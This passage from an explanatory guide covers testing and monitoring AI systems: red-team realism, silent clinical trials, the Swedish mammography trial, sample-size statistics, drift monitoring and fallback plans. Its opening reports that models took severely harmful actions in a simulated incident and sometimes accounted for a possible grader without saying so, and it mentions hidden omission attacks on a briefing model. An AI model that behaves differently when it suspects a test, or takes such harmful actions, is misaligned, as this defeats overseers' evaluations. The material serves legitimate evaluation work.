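Anthropic later recreated parts of the incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The newer models took such an action only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about inferring how they would behave in real situations from the 30% figure.

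Counting a model's statements that it might be in a test is an unreliable way to measure how often it takes that possibility into account. Opus 5 wrote such statements less often than three other recent Claude models. But Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found signs that it sometimes took a possible grader into account without writing so. Anthropic also admits that its first report on the incidents relied too heavily on the models' statements about what they believed.

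Testers can make an exercise look less like a test by using real past reports, with their usual layout, spelling mistakes and timing, and by hiding one attack among 30 ordinary items. Realism may raise or lower the attacks' success rate. In the 2026 competition, attacks succeeded least often in the coding scenarios (2.5%), which the organisers had based on real transcripts. The rate was 4.8% for agents that used other software tools, often with simulated results. The tasks also differed in other ways, so realism may not be the cause.

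A more direct check is to change only the signs of a test. Anthropic did this by editing the record of the PyPI incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, then rerunning the model from that point. Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The flood desk could run its omission attack 50 times with ordinary reports and 50 times with the word "exercise" at the top of each. If the village is missing from 17 briefings in the first set and three in the second, the model's behaviour depends on signs of a test, and the team should look for any that remain in the ordinary reports. If the two counts are similar, the desk can be somewhat more confident in its results, though the model might respond to a sign that nobody thought to vary.

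## Real-world trials and monitoring after release

A red team attacks a copy of a system at times the testers choose. To find out how often the system fails in ordinary use, testers have to run it on live data. They can limit the harm by giving it influence over decisions in stages:

| Stage | Who acts on the outputs | What testers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Nobody | Accuracy on live data |
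| Limited trial | A few staff, who check every output | Whether staff catch errors and benefit from correct outputs |
| Randomised comparison | Staff in one of two randomly chosen groups | Whether results improve |
| Staged release | Staff in a few places, then in more | Problems that appear as use grows |
| Full use | All staff | Whether performance lasts |

At every stage, someone must be able to switch the system off, and the old method must still work.

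### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the system processes live data and testers record its outputs, but nobody acts on them. This tests the system on the current mix of cases and the current equipment, which old training data may not reflect, as *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* points out. Hiding the outputs also keeps staff from relying on a wrong one, which is why an NHS evaluation of chest X-ray software, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, began in shadow operation.

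Medical researchers often call this a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one in Toronto, of a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. The model's AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen kidney that needs surgery a higher score than one that doesn't. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On a random fifth of the original images, the model's AUROC was 0.90.

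From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on new patients without showing clinicians the predictions. The AUROC fell to 0.50. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged every kidney, giving it 100% sensitivity and zero specificity, so a trial that counted only missed cases would not have revealed the failure.

The researchers first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the blockage on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. They then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs before running the model raised the AUROC to 0.84 without adding age or side.

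The researchers had tried several repairs on the same images, so that figure might have overstated how well the last one worked. They retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on new patients, where it scored 0.92. Its specificity was still only 52%, so it flagged almost half of the kidneys that did not need surgery.

Testers also need a way to establish the right answer for each live case. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical scores, but far fewer described checking the outputs against what was clinically true at the site. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) notes that no formal guidelines for silent trials exist. In the Toronto trial, testers judged the model by whether surgeons eventually operated, so it could score well by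 copying any bad habits the surgeons had.

Flood models have a similar problem with live inputs. Developers usually train them on reconstructions of past weather, which specialists make after the observations have come in. In use, the models get weather forecasts instead, which have their own errors. A test on reconstructed weather therefore gives a model information that nobody would have had when the forecast was made.

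Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026), in *AIFL*, tried to close this gap at the European weather centre ECMWF. They trained a flood model on 40 years of reconstructed weather, then trained it further on forecasts that ECMWF had issued from 2016 to 2019. In a test on 2,000 river basins from 2021 to 2024, it raised no false alarms for floods of up to the 50-year level (the size a river reaches once in 50 years on average), but it missed some floods, especially the rarest. The lack of false alarms is hard to interpret without the number of floods caught, because a model that never issued a warning would also raise none.

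### Defining a correct warning

Before a shadow period begins, testers should write down what counts as a hit, because the definition can completely change the result. Google's flood model supplies forecasts in more than 80 countries. Its developers counted a hit when the modelled and observed river flows each crossed their own flood threshold within two days of each other. They calculated the threshold for modelled flow from the model's past output and the one for observed flow from measurements.

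Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, scored the same outputs under stricter rules, using only the model's estimates of current flow. When modelled and real floods had to fall on the same day, the median F1 score for five-year floods fell from about 0.42 to under 0.20. (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect model scores 1.) When they also used the measured threshold for both modelled and measured flows, the model caught fewer than 6% of 100-year floods, and only about 1% of its warnings of such floods were correct.

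These rules are harsh in some ways. A flood predicted one day late counts as both a miss and a false alarm. If a model always underestimates by 20%, an agency can correct for it by lowering the alarm threshold, which is roughly what separate thresholds do. But even under the developers' own rules, the model missed 66% of 10-year floods and 86% of 100-year floods.

Google says, in an account reproduced by PreventionWeb, that work with the Czech weather service showed its forecasts to be about as good as those of traditional models tuned to local rivers. That doesn't contradict the low scores for rare floods worldwide, since local models may miss rare floods too. Li, Razavi and colleagues also found that Google's model beat the older global system it was originally compared with, though they consider that system a weak benchmark.

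The flood desk needs a definition of a hit that matches how its officers use warnings. The desk might count an alarm as a hit only if it sounds at least three hours before water reaches the first street, because evacuating a district takes that long.

### Human review and staged release

In a limited trial, staff see the AI outputs and can act on them after checking them. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) says that human experts remain responsible for evaluating AI outputs and acting on them. WMO's *Artificial intelligence* describes a pilot in Malawi in which forecasters produce AI forecasts themselves and compare them with their existing forecasts.

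In such a trial, a duty officer who reads the AI forecast first may simply agree with it. The desk could ask officers to record their own decision, look at the forecast, and then record a final decision. Suppose officers make 300 decisions and get 20 wrong on their own. After seeing the forecast, they correct nine of those errors but change four right decisions to wrong ones, so the total falls from 20 errors to 15. The four new errors deserve the closest study because they show when officers trust the model too much.

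ECMWF releases its AI weather model in stages. The model was experimental for some months before it became operational in February 2025, and it has since run alongside the physics-based model (ECMWF, 2025). For the second version, *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (Altintas, Kuilman and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to run the old and new versions in parallel for about a month. Users could test their software on the new data but not use it in real services.

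The flood desk could use a new model in one district, then in three, then in all 12. The first district should flood fairly often, because otherwise the stage will produce little evidence. The water-level rules should also work well there, so that the desk can fall back on them if the model fails. Some problems will appear only at full scale, as Waymo's backlog of requests did.

### How many cases a claim needs

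Suppose a supplier claims that its system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. If the failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim at 95% confidence, testers need enough cases that a system failing exactly 1 time in 10,000 would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect record:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000

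*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut to surgeons: after n cases without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n.

If one failure occurs, testers use the chance of seeing no more than one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

With p = 0.0001, this requires about 47,400 cases.

| Failures seen | Cases needed | Chance that a system failing 1 in 20,000 times passes |
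|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% |

The last column treats each row as a separate test that allows up to that row's number of failures. A system twice as good as the claim would usually fail each of the three tests, so testers should also plan for the risk of rejecting a good system, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) does. Looser claims need far fewer test cases. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that 45 cases without a failure, or 77 with one, are enough to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

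Testers should fix the number of cases in advance. If they plan for 30,000 but extend the test to 47,400 after seeing one failure, a system that fails exactly 1 time in 10,000 has an overall 7.6% chance of passing, instead of 5%.

The 95% level is a convention. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* instead bases the level on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the odds that the system is unsafe should be below 1 to L before release. Suppose testers think a system is equally likely to never fail or to fail 1 time in 10,000. With L = 100, they would need about 46,000 cases without a failure.

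### What the calculation assumes

A trial of 30,000 cases can provide much less evidence than it seems to. The flood model produces a forecast for 12 districts every 15 minutes, or 1,152 forecasts a day, so a supplier could reach 30,000 in about 26 days. If those days were dry, the trial would contain no floods. The forecasts also aren't independent, because a broken gauge could spoil hundreds in a row.

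Only floods count towards the desk's pass mark. To support a detection rate above 90% at 95% confidence, the model would have to catch 29 floods without missing one, which would take almost ten years at three floods a year. A live trial can check the data links, the false alarms and the officers' behaviour, but most of the evidence about detection has to come from past and simulated floods.

The calculation also assumes that the trial cases are a random sample of future ones. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* notes that existing test cases often don't follow the expected mix of conditions. Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 cases in ordinary rain and once in 500 during snowmelt. A trial without snowmelt would probably support the 1 in 10,000 claim. If snowmelt later made up 5% of cases, the failure rate would be 1.1 in 10,000, and the claim would be false. Updating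 the software can also invalidate the claim, because the earlier cases tested a different version.

The assumption that future reports will resemble past ones fails when there is an attacker, who looks for inputs that the system will mishandle, just as a spammer looks for a message that the spam filter will pass. If a system handles thirty thousand honest reports without a failure, that is no evidence that it will withstand a hidden instruction that a hoaxer has found by trial and error.

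### The Swedish mammography trial

Shadow operation measures a model's accuracy, but not whether people do better with the model than without it. A randomised trial can measure that. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026) reports the best example so far, a Swedish trial of breast screening.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two groups. In the group that received ordinary screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them. Because the assignment was random, differences in age or health between the groups are unlikely to explain a large difference in results.

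The researchers built in a safety check. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that after the first 80,033 women, screening with AI had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and screening without it had found 5.1. The difference was not quite statistically significant, but it was good evidence that detection had not fallen.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
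| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The main measure, shown in the last row, was cancers that appeared between screenings. These are often cancers that the screening missed, and they matter to the patient. Sensitivity, by contrast, can rise partly because screening finds slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm.

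The rate of cancers between screenings was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The rates correspond to about 82 women with AI and 93 without. If AI made no difference, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 13, so the gap of 11 could easily be due to chance.

The trial still achieved its aim of showing that AI did not make things much worse. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of less than 20%, and the upper end of the confidence interval was just below that. A trial would need roughly 590,000 women in each group, about 11 times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction.

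The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). The results support using the software as the trial did, because it found a larger share of cancers without more false positives and reduced the radiologists' reading work.

### What the trial proves for other clinics

The trial tested the software together with the rules radiologists followed when using it, so it does not establish how the software would perform alone or how a clinic would fare if its radiologists followed different rules. The software was Transpara version 1.7.0, according to Hall (2026) in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. A clinic that buys a rival product or a later version of Transpara can't assume the same results.

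Random assignment made the two groups of women alike, but the results may not apply in countries that screen differently. Swedish women at ordinary risk are invited every 18 months to two years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. A longer gap leaves more time for cancers to appear between screenings. The trial also compared AI-supported screening with readings by two radiologists. Germany normally uses two as well, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, but a country that uses one would be replacing a different practice.

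A new scanner or image archive could also make a mammography system useless, as the change of file format in Toronto did to a good model. Most clinics cannot repeat the full Swedish trial, but they should start with shadow operation on their own machines. Within weeks, a clinic could compare the share of women the software flags with the share its radiologists recall, and investigate any large difference.

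A flood agency can't withhold warnings from half its residents to run a comparison, but it could randomly choose which shifts use an AI briefing for the duty officer and which use one written by staff, with the water-level rules running on every shift. A few months would be enough to compare how long each kind of briefing takes and how many reports it leaves out, but not how many floods are missed.

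### Comparing new inputs with old ones

After release, the quickest thing to monitor is the input data, because nobody has to wait for outcomes. Suppose the flood desk's language model received three kinds of report during the trial, and the mix has since changed. The population stability index (PSI) adds up the change over all the kinds:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

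| Source | Old share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council notices | 50% | 30% | −0.2 × ln 0.6 = 0.10 |
| News pages | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Residents' messages | 20% | 40% | 0.2 × ln 2 = 0.14 |
| Total | | | 0.24 |

By a common rule of thumb, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 indicates a small change in the data, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate one, and above 0.25 a large one. These cutoffs are conventions, and a high PSI does not show that the system has become less accurate. Residents write more messages during a storm, so heavy rain alone may explain a PSI of 0.24. Comparing those messages with ones from earlier storms would cause fewer false alarms than comparing them with messages from an average month.

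Small samples also cause false alarms. Even if the true mix has not changed, a day with 20 reports has roughly a 37% chance of a PSI above 0.1. With 200 reports, the chance is below 0.01%. Running many checks increases the number of false alarms. Waiting for a second day of unusual readings would remove many of them, but a real fault would go unexamined for an extra day.

### Silent changes

A PSI of zero doesn't rule out concept shift. If builders raise a riverbank, for example, the same water level no longer causes a flood. The index also covers only the variables someone chose to track. In Toronto, a monitor that tracked only the patients' sex would have missed the change of file format.

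Changes made by a supplier can also go unnoticed. *AI takes CEMS flood forecasting into a new era*, by Zsoter, Chevallier and colleagues, reports that the European and global flood warning systems have used forecasts from ECMWF's AI weather model since September 2025. On 12 May 2026, ECMWF upgraded both its AI and its physics-based models (ECMWF, 2026). An upgrade like this can change a flood model's inputs overnight, even if the flood model's own developers have changed nothing. ECMWF gave months of notice, and Altintas and colleagues warned users who had not tested their software that they might find files missing. A slight change in the usual amount of forecast rain is harder to spot than a missing file.

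To detect changes to the software, the desk can keep 200 old cases and rerun them every night. If a predictive model gives different outputs for identical inputs, somebody has changed the model, its settings or the code around it. For a language model, whose answers can vary between runs, the desk would compare how often each fact appears over many runs. This check can't detect changes in the river, which show up only in outcomes.

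### Late outcomes and audits

Some outcomes take years to measure. A clinic that screened 10,000 women with the Swedish system would expect about 16 cancers between screenings and would have to wait up to two years to count them all. That count would typically vary by about four through chance, so the clinic could not tell whether a 25% increase was real. It would do better to pool its results with those of other clinics and, in the meantime, watch earlier signs such as the share of women it recalls.

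Staff should group cases by prediction date and compare the groups after the same waiting time. Otherwise the latest month will always look misleadingly good, because most of its failures haven't been discovered yet.

Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. If the flood desk issues a warning and the agency closes a barrier, the street stays dry and the warning looks like a false alarm. The desk should therefore record whether the district flooded, how high the water rose, and what people did. It should also score different outputs separately, because AI weather models perform better on some weather variables than on others, as Shi (2026) notes in a poster on the US weather agency's AI forecasts.

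Until outcomes are known, staff can estimate the error rate by auditing a sample of reports. Suppose the language model processes 1,000 reports in a week and flags 50 as doubtful. Staff check all 50 and find ten errors. They also check a random tenth of the other 950 and find two errors, which suggests about 20 errors in that group. The estimated total is 30 errors, or 3% of all reports, and two-thirds of them are in reports the model did not flag. Dividing the 12 errors found by the 145 reports checked would give 8%, which is far too high because staff checked a larger share of the flagged reports than of the others.

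### Abstention and confident errors

A system can abstain when its confidence is low and pass the case to a person or another model. Testers can score abstention with a penalty for wrong answers. In live use, abstaining often helps while the data stay familiar. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a small language model got 7.3% of 1,218 test questions wrong. Among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence, 2.6% were wrong.

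The benefit depends on who gets the cases the system passes on. In the same study, passing the least confident 10% of questions to a larger model raised the combined accuracy from 92.7% to 93.4%. Passing on half of them lowered it to 87.7%, because the larger model was less accurate overall. *READY or Not* (2026) points out that the share of cases a system passes on does not determine whether a deployment is acceptable, since it does not measure what happens to those cases. At the flood desk, those cases might join a queue that is already too long.

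Abstention, where a model withholds its least confident answers, can stop helping when the data is unfamiliar. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Accuracy*) trained simple classifiers on top of 16 existing image models and tested them on satellite and aerial pictures, both clean and with simulated cloud, motion blur or sensor noise at five strengths. On clean pictures, setting aside the least confident 10% of answers raised the accuracy of the rest. As the pictures got worse, this gain shrank to nothing, and for a few models it became a small loss. Under the thickest cloud, average accuracy was 15%, but the models remained overconfident.

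Deferring on low confidence failed because many errors came with high confidence. On average across the tests, about 10% of pictures strongly changed the model's internal activity and still produced a confident wrong answer. The share was 14% for models trained on satellite or aerial images and 6% for models trained on ordinary photographs.

Temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts all of a model's confidence levels by one factor, had no useful effect on cloudy pictures because developers set the factor using clean ones. Another standard correction roughly halved the gap between confidence and accuracy under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean pictures.

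Lehmann and colleagues used artificial cloud and noise and did not retrain the underlying image models, which might have changed the result. Even so, the flood desk should not rely on its model's confidence to reveal a bad satellite image. It should test whether the model abstains on deliberately spoiled images and count the confident errors.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A separate detector can look for unfamiliar inputs without using the model's confidence. One common method records the model's internal activity for each training image. When a new image arrives, the detector measures how far its activity is from that of the most similar training images and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a limit. Developers might set the limit so that 1% of familiar images cause an alarm, then measure how many spoiled images the detector catches.

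Lehmann and colleagues consider a model's internal activity a more promising signal than its confidence, but they say it is an open question whether such signals lead to better-calibrated predictions. Their results suggest that a detector based on internal activity would have a weaker signal in the models that made the most confident errors. Those models had learned from satellite or aerial images, and cloud and noise changed their internal activity less than that of the other models, although their accuracy fell just as much.

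Detectors also miss false data that look familiar, so the desk should keep its ordinary checks, such as comparing neighbouring gauges and measuring cloud cover in satellite images.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) uses the term "explicit fallback" for an action chosen in advance for when a detector raises an alarm. It cautions that having a fallback does not make a system robust to shifts in general.

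### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a single forecast into a range with a known hit rate. Suppose the flood model has forecast 99 past river peaks that it did not train on. The desk lists the 99 errors, ignoring their direction, and sorts them from smallest to largest. For a 90% range, it takes the error in position

(99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90

If the 90th error is 35 centimetres, a forecast of 2.10 metres becomes a range of 1.75 to 2.45 metres. For a yes-or-no question, the same method gives a set of possible answers. If the set contains both "flood" and "no flood", the system passes the case to the duty officer.

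The range will contain the true peak at least 90% of the time if new cases resemble the 99 old ones. This holds even for a poor model, but the range will then be too wide to be useful. The guarantee no longer holds if the data distribution shifts or an attacker manipulates the data.

The 90% is also an average over all cases. If 2% of peaks are floods, a range that contains 91% of ordinary peaks and only 40% of floods still contains 90% of peaks overall. The desk should calculate a separate range for high water if it has data on enough past floods.

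The method is also useful for monitoring. If the ranges still work, there is about a 0.2% chance that they contain 80 or fewer of the next 100 independent peaks. A result that low would be good evidence that the river, the gauges or the model has changed.

### Fallback, rollback and incident reports

The flood desk should decide before release which events will stop the system, because it is hard to think clearly about this during a storm. Its list might include:

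| Trigger | Immediate action | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|
| The operating conditions fail, for instance because too few gauges report | The software switches to the water-level rules and alerts the officer | Gauges agree with their neighbours for 24 hours |
| The model misses a flood | The water-level rules take over in all districts | Testers reproduce the failure and a fix passes |
| A briefing leaves out a true report of flooding | Officers read the reports themselves | Repeated runs on the same reports include it |
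| Outputs on the 200 old cases change without notice | Engineers restore the previous version | The new version passes shadow operation |
| The ranges contain 80 or fewer of the last 100 peaks | Officers stop using the ranges, and testers look for the cause | New ranges work on fresh data |
| PSI stays above 0.25 for two days | An analyst investigates and doubles the audit sample | None, because the system keeps running |

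Fallback replaces the AI system with a simpler method, while rollback replaces it with an earlier version. Rollback helps when an update caused the problem. It does not help when the river has changed, and it can fail when the input data have changed. During the May 2026 upgrade, ECMWF also stopped running several experimental AI weather models, including Aurora and FourCastNet. An agency using one of these models as its backup would have lost it that day.

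To roll back, engineers need the old software, its settings, its thresholds and a copy of the data it used. If someone has planted false reports, the engineers also need an archive from before the attack. They should practise and time the rollback, because one that takes six hours would finish too late for a flood that arrives in three hours.

The duty officer should be able to switch to the water-level rules without asking anyone. Switching back should require the safety director's approval, so that a tired officer doesn't restart a faulty system to save work.

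An incident report should give the time, the inputs, the software version, the output, what the officer did and what happened afterwards. The desk should also report near misses, such as a false briefing that an officer corrected just before issuing a warning. It should get the basic facts to the supplier and any other agencies using the system within a day, because the same fault may soon affect those agencies. The explanation of the cause can come later.

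Triggers that are too sensitive can also lower the detection rate. Suppose the AI system detects 90% of floods and the water-level rules detect 70%. If false alarms keep the desk on the water-level rules 5% of the time, and floods are as likely then as at any other time, the desk's detection rate falls from 90% to 89%. If false alarms keep it on those rules 30% of the time, the rate falls to 84%, and the desk should repair its monitoring before adding more triggers.
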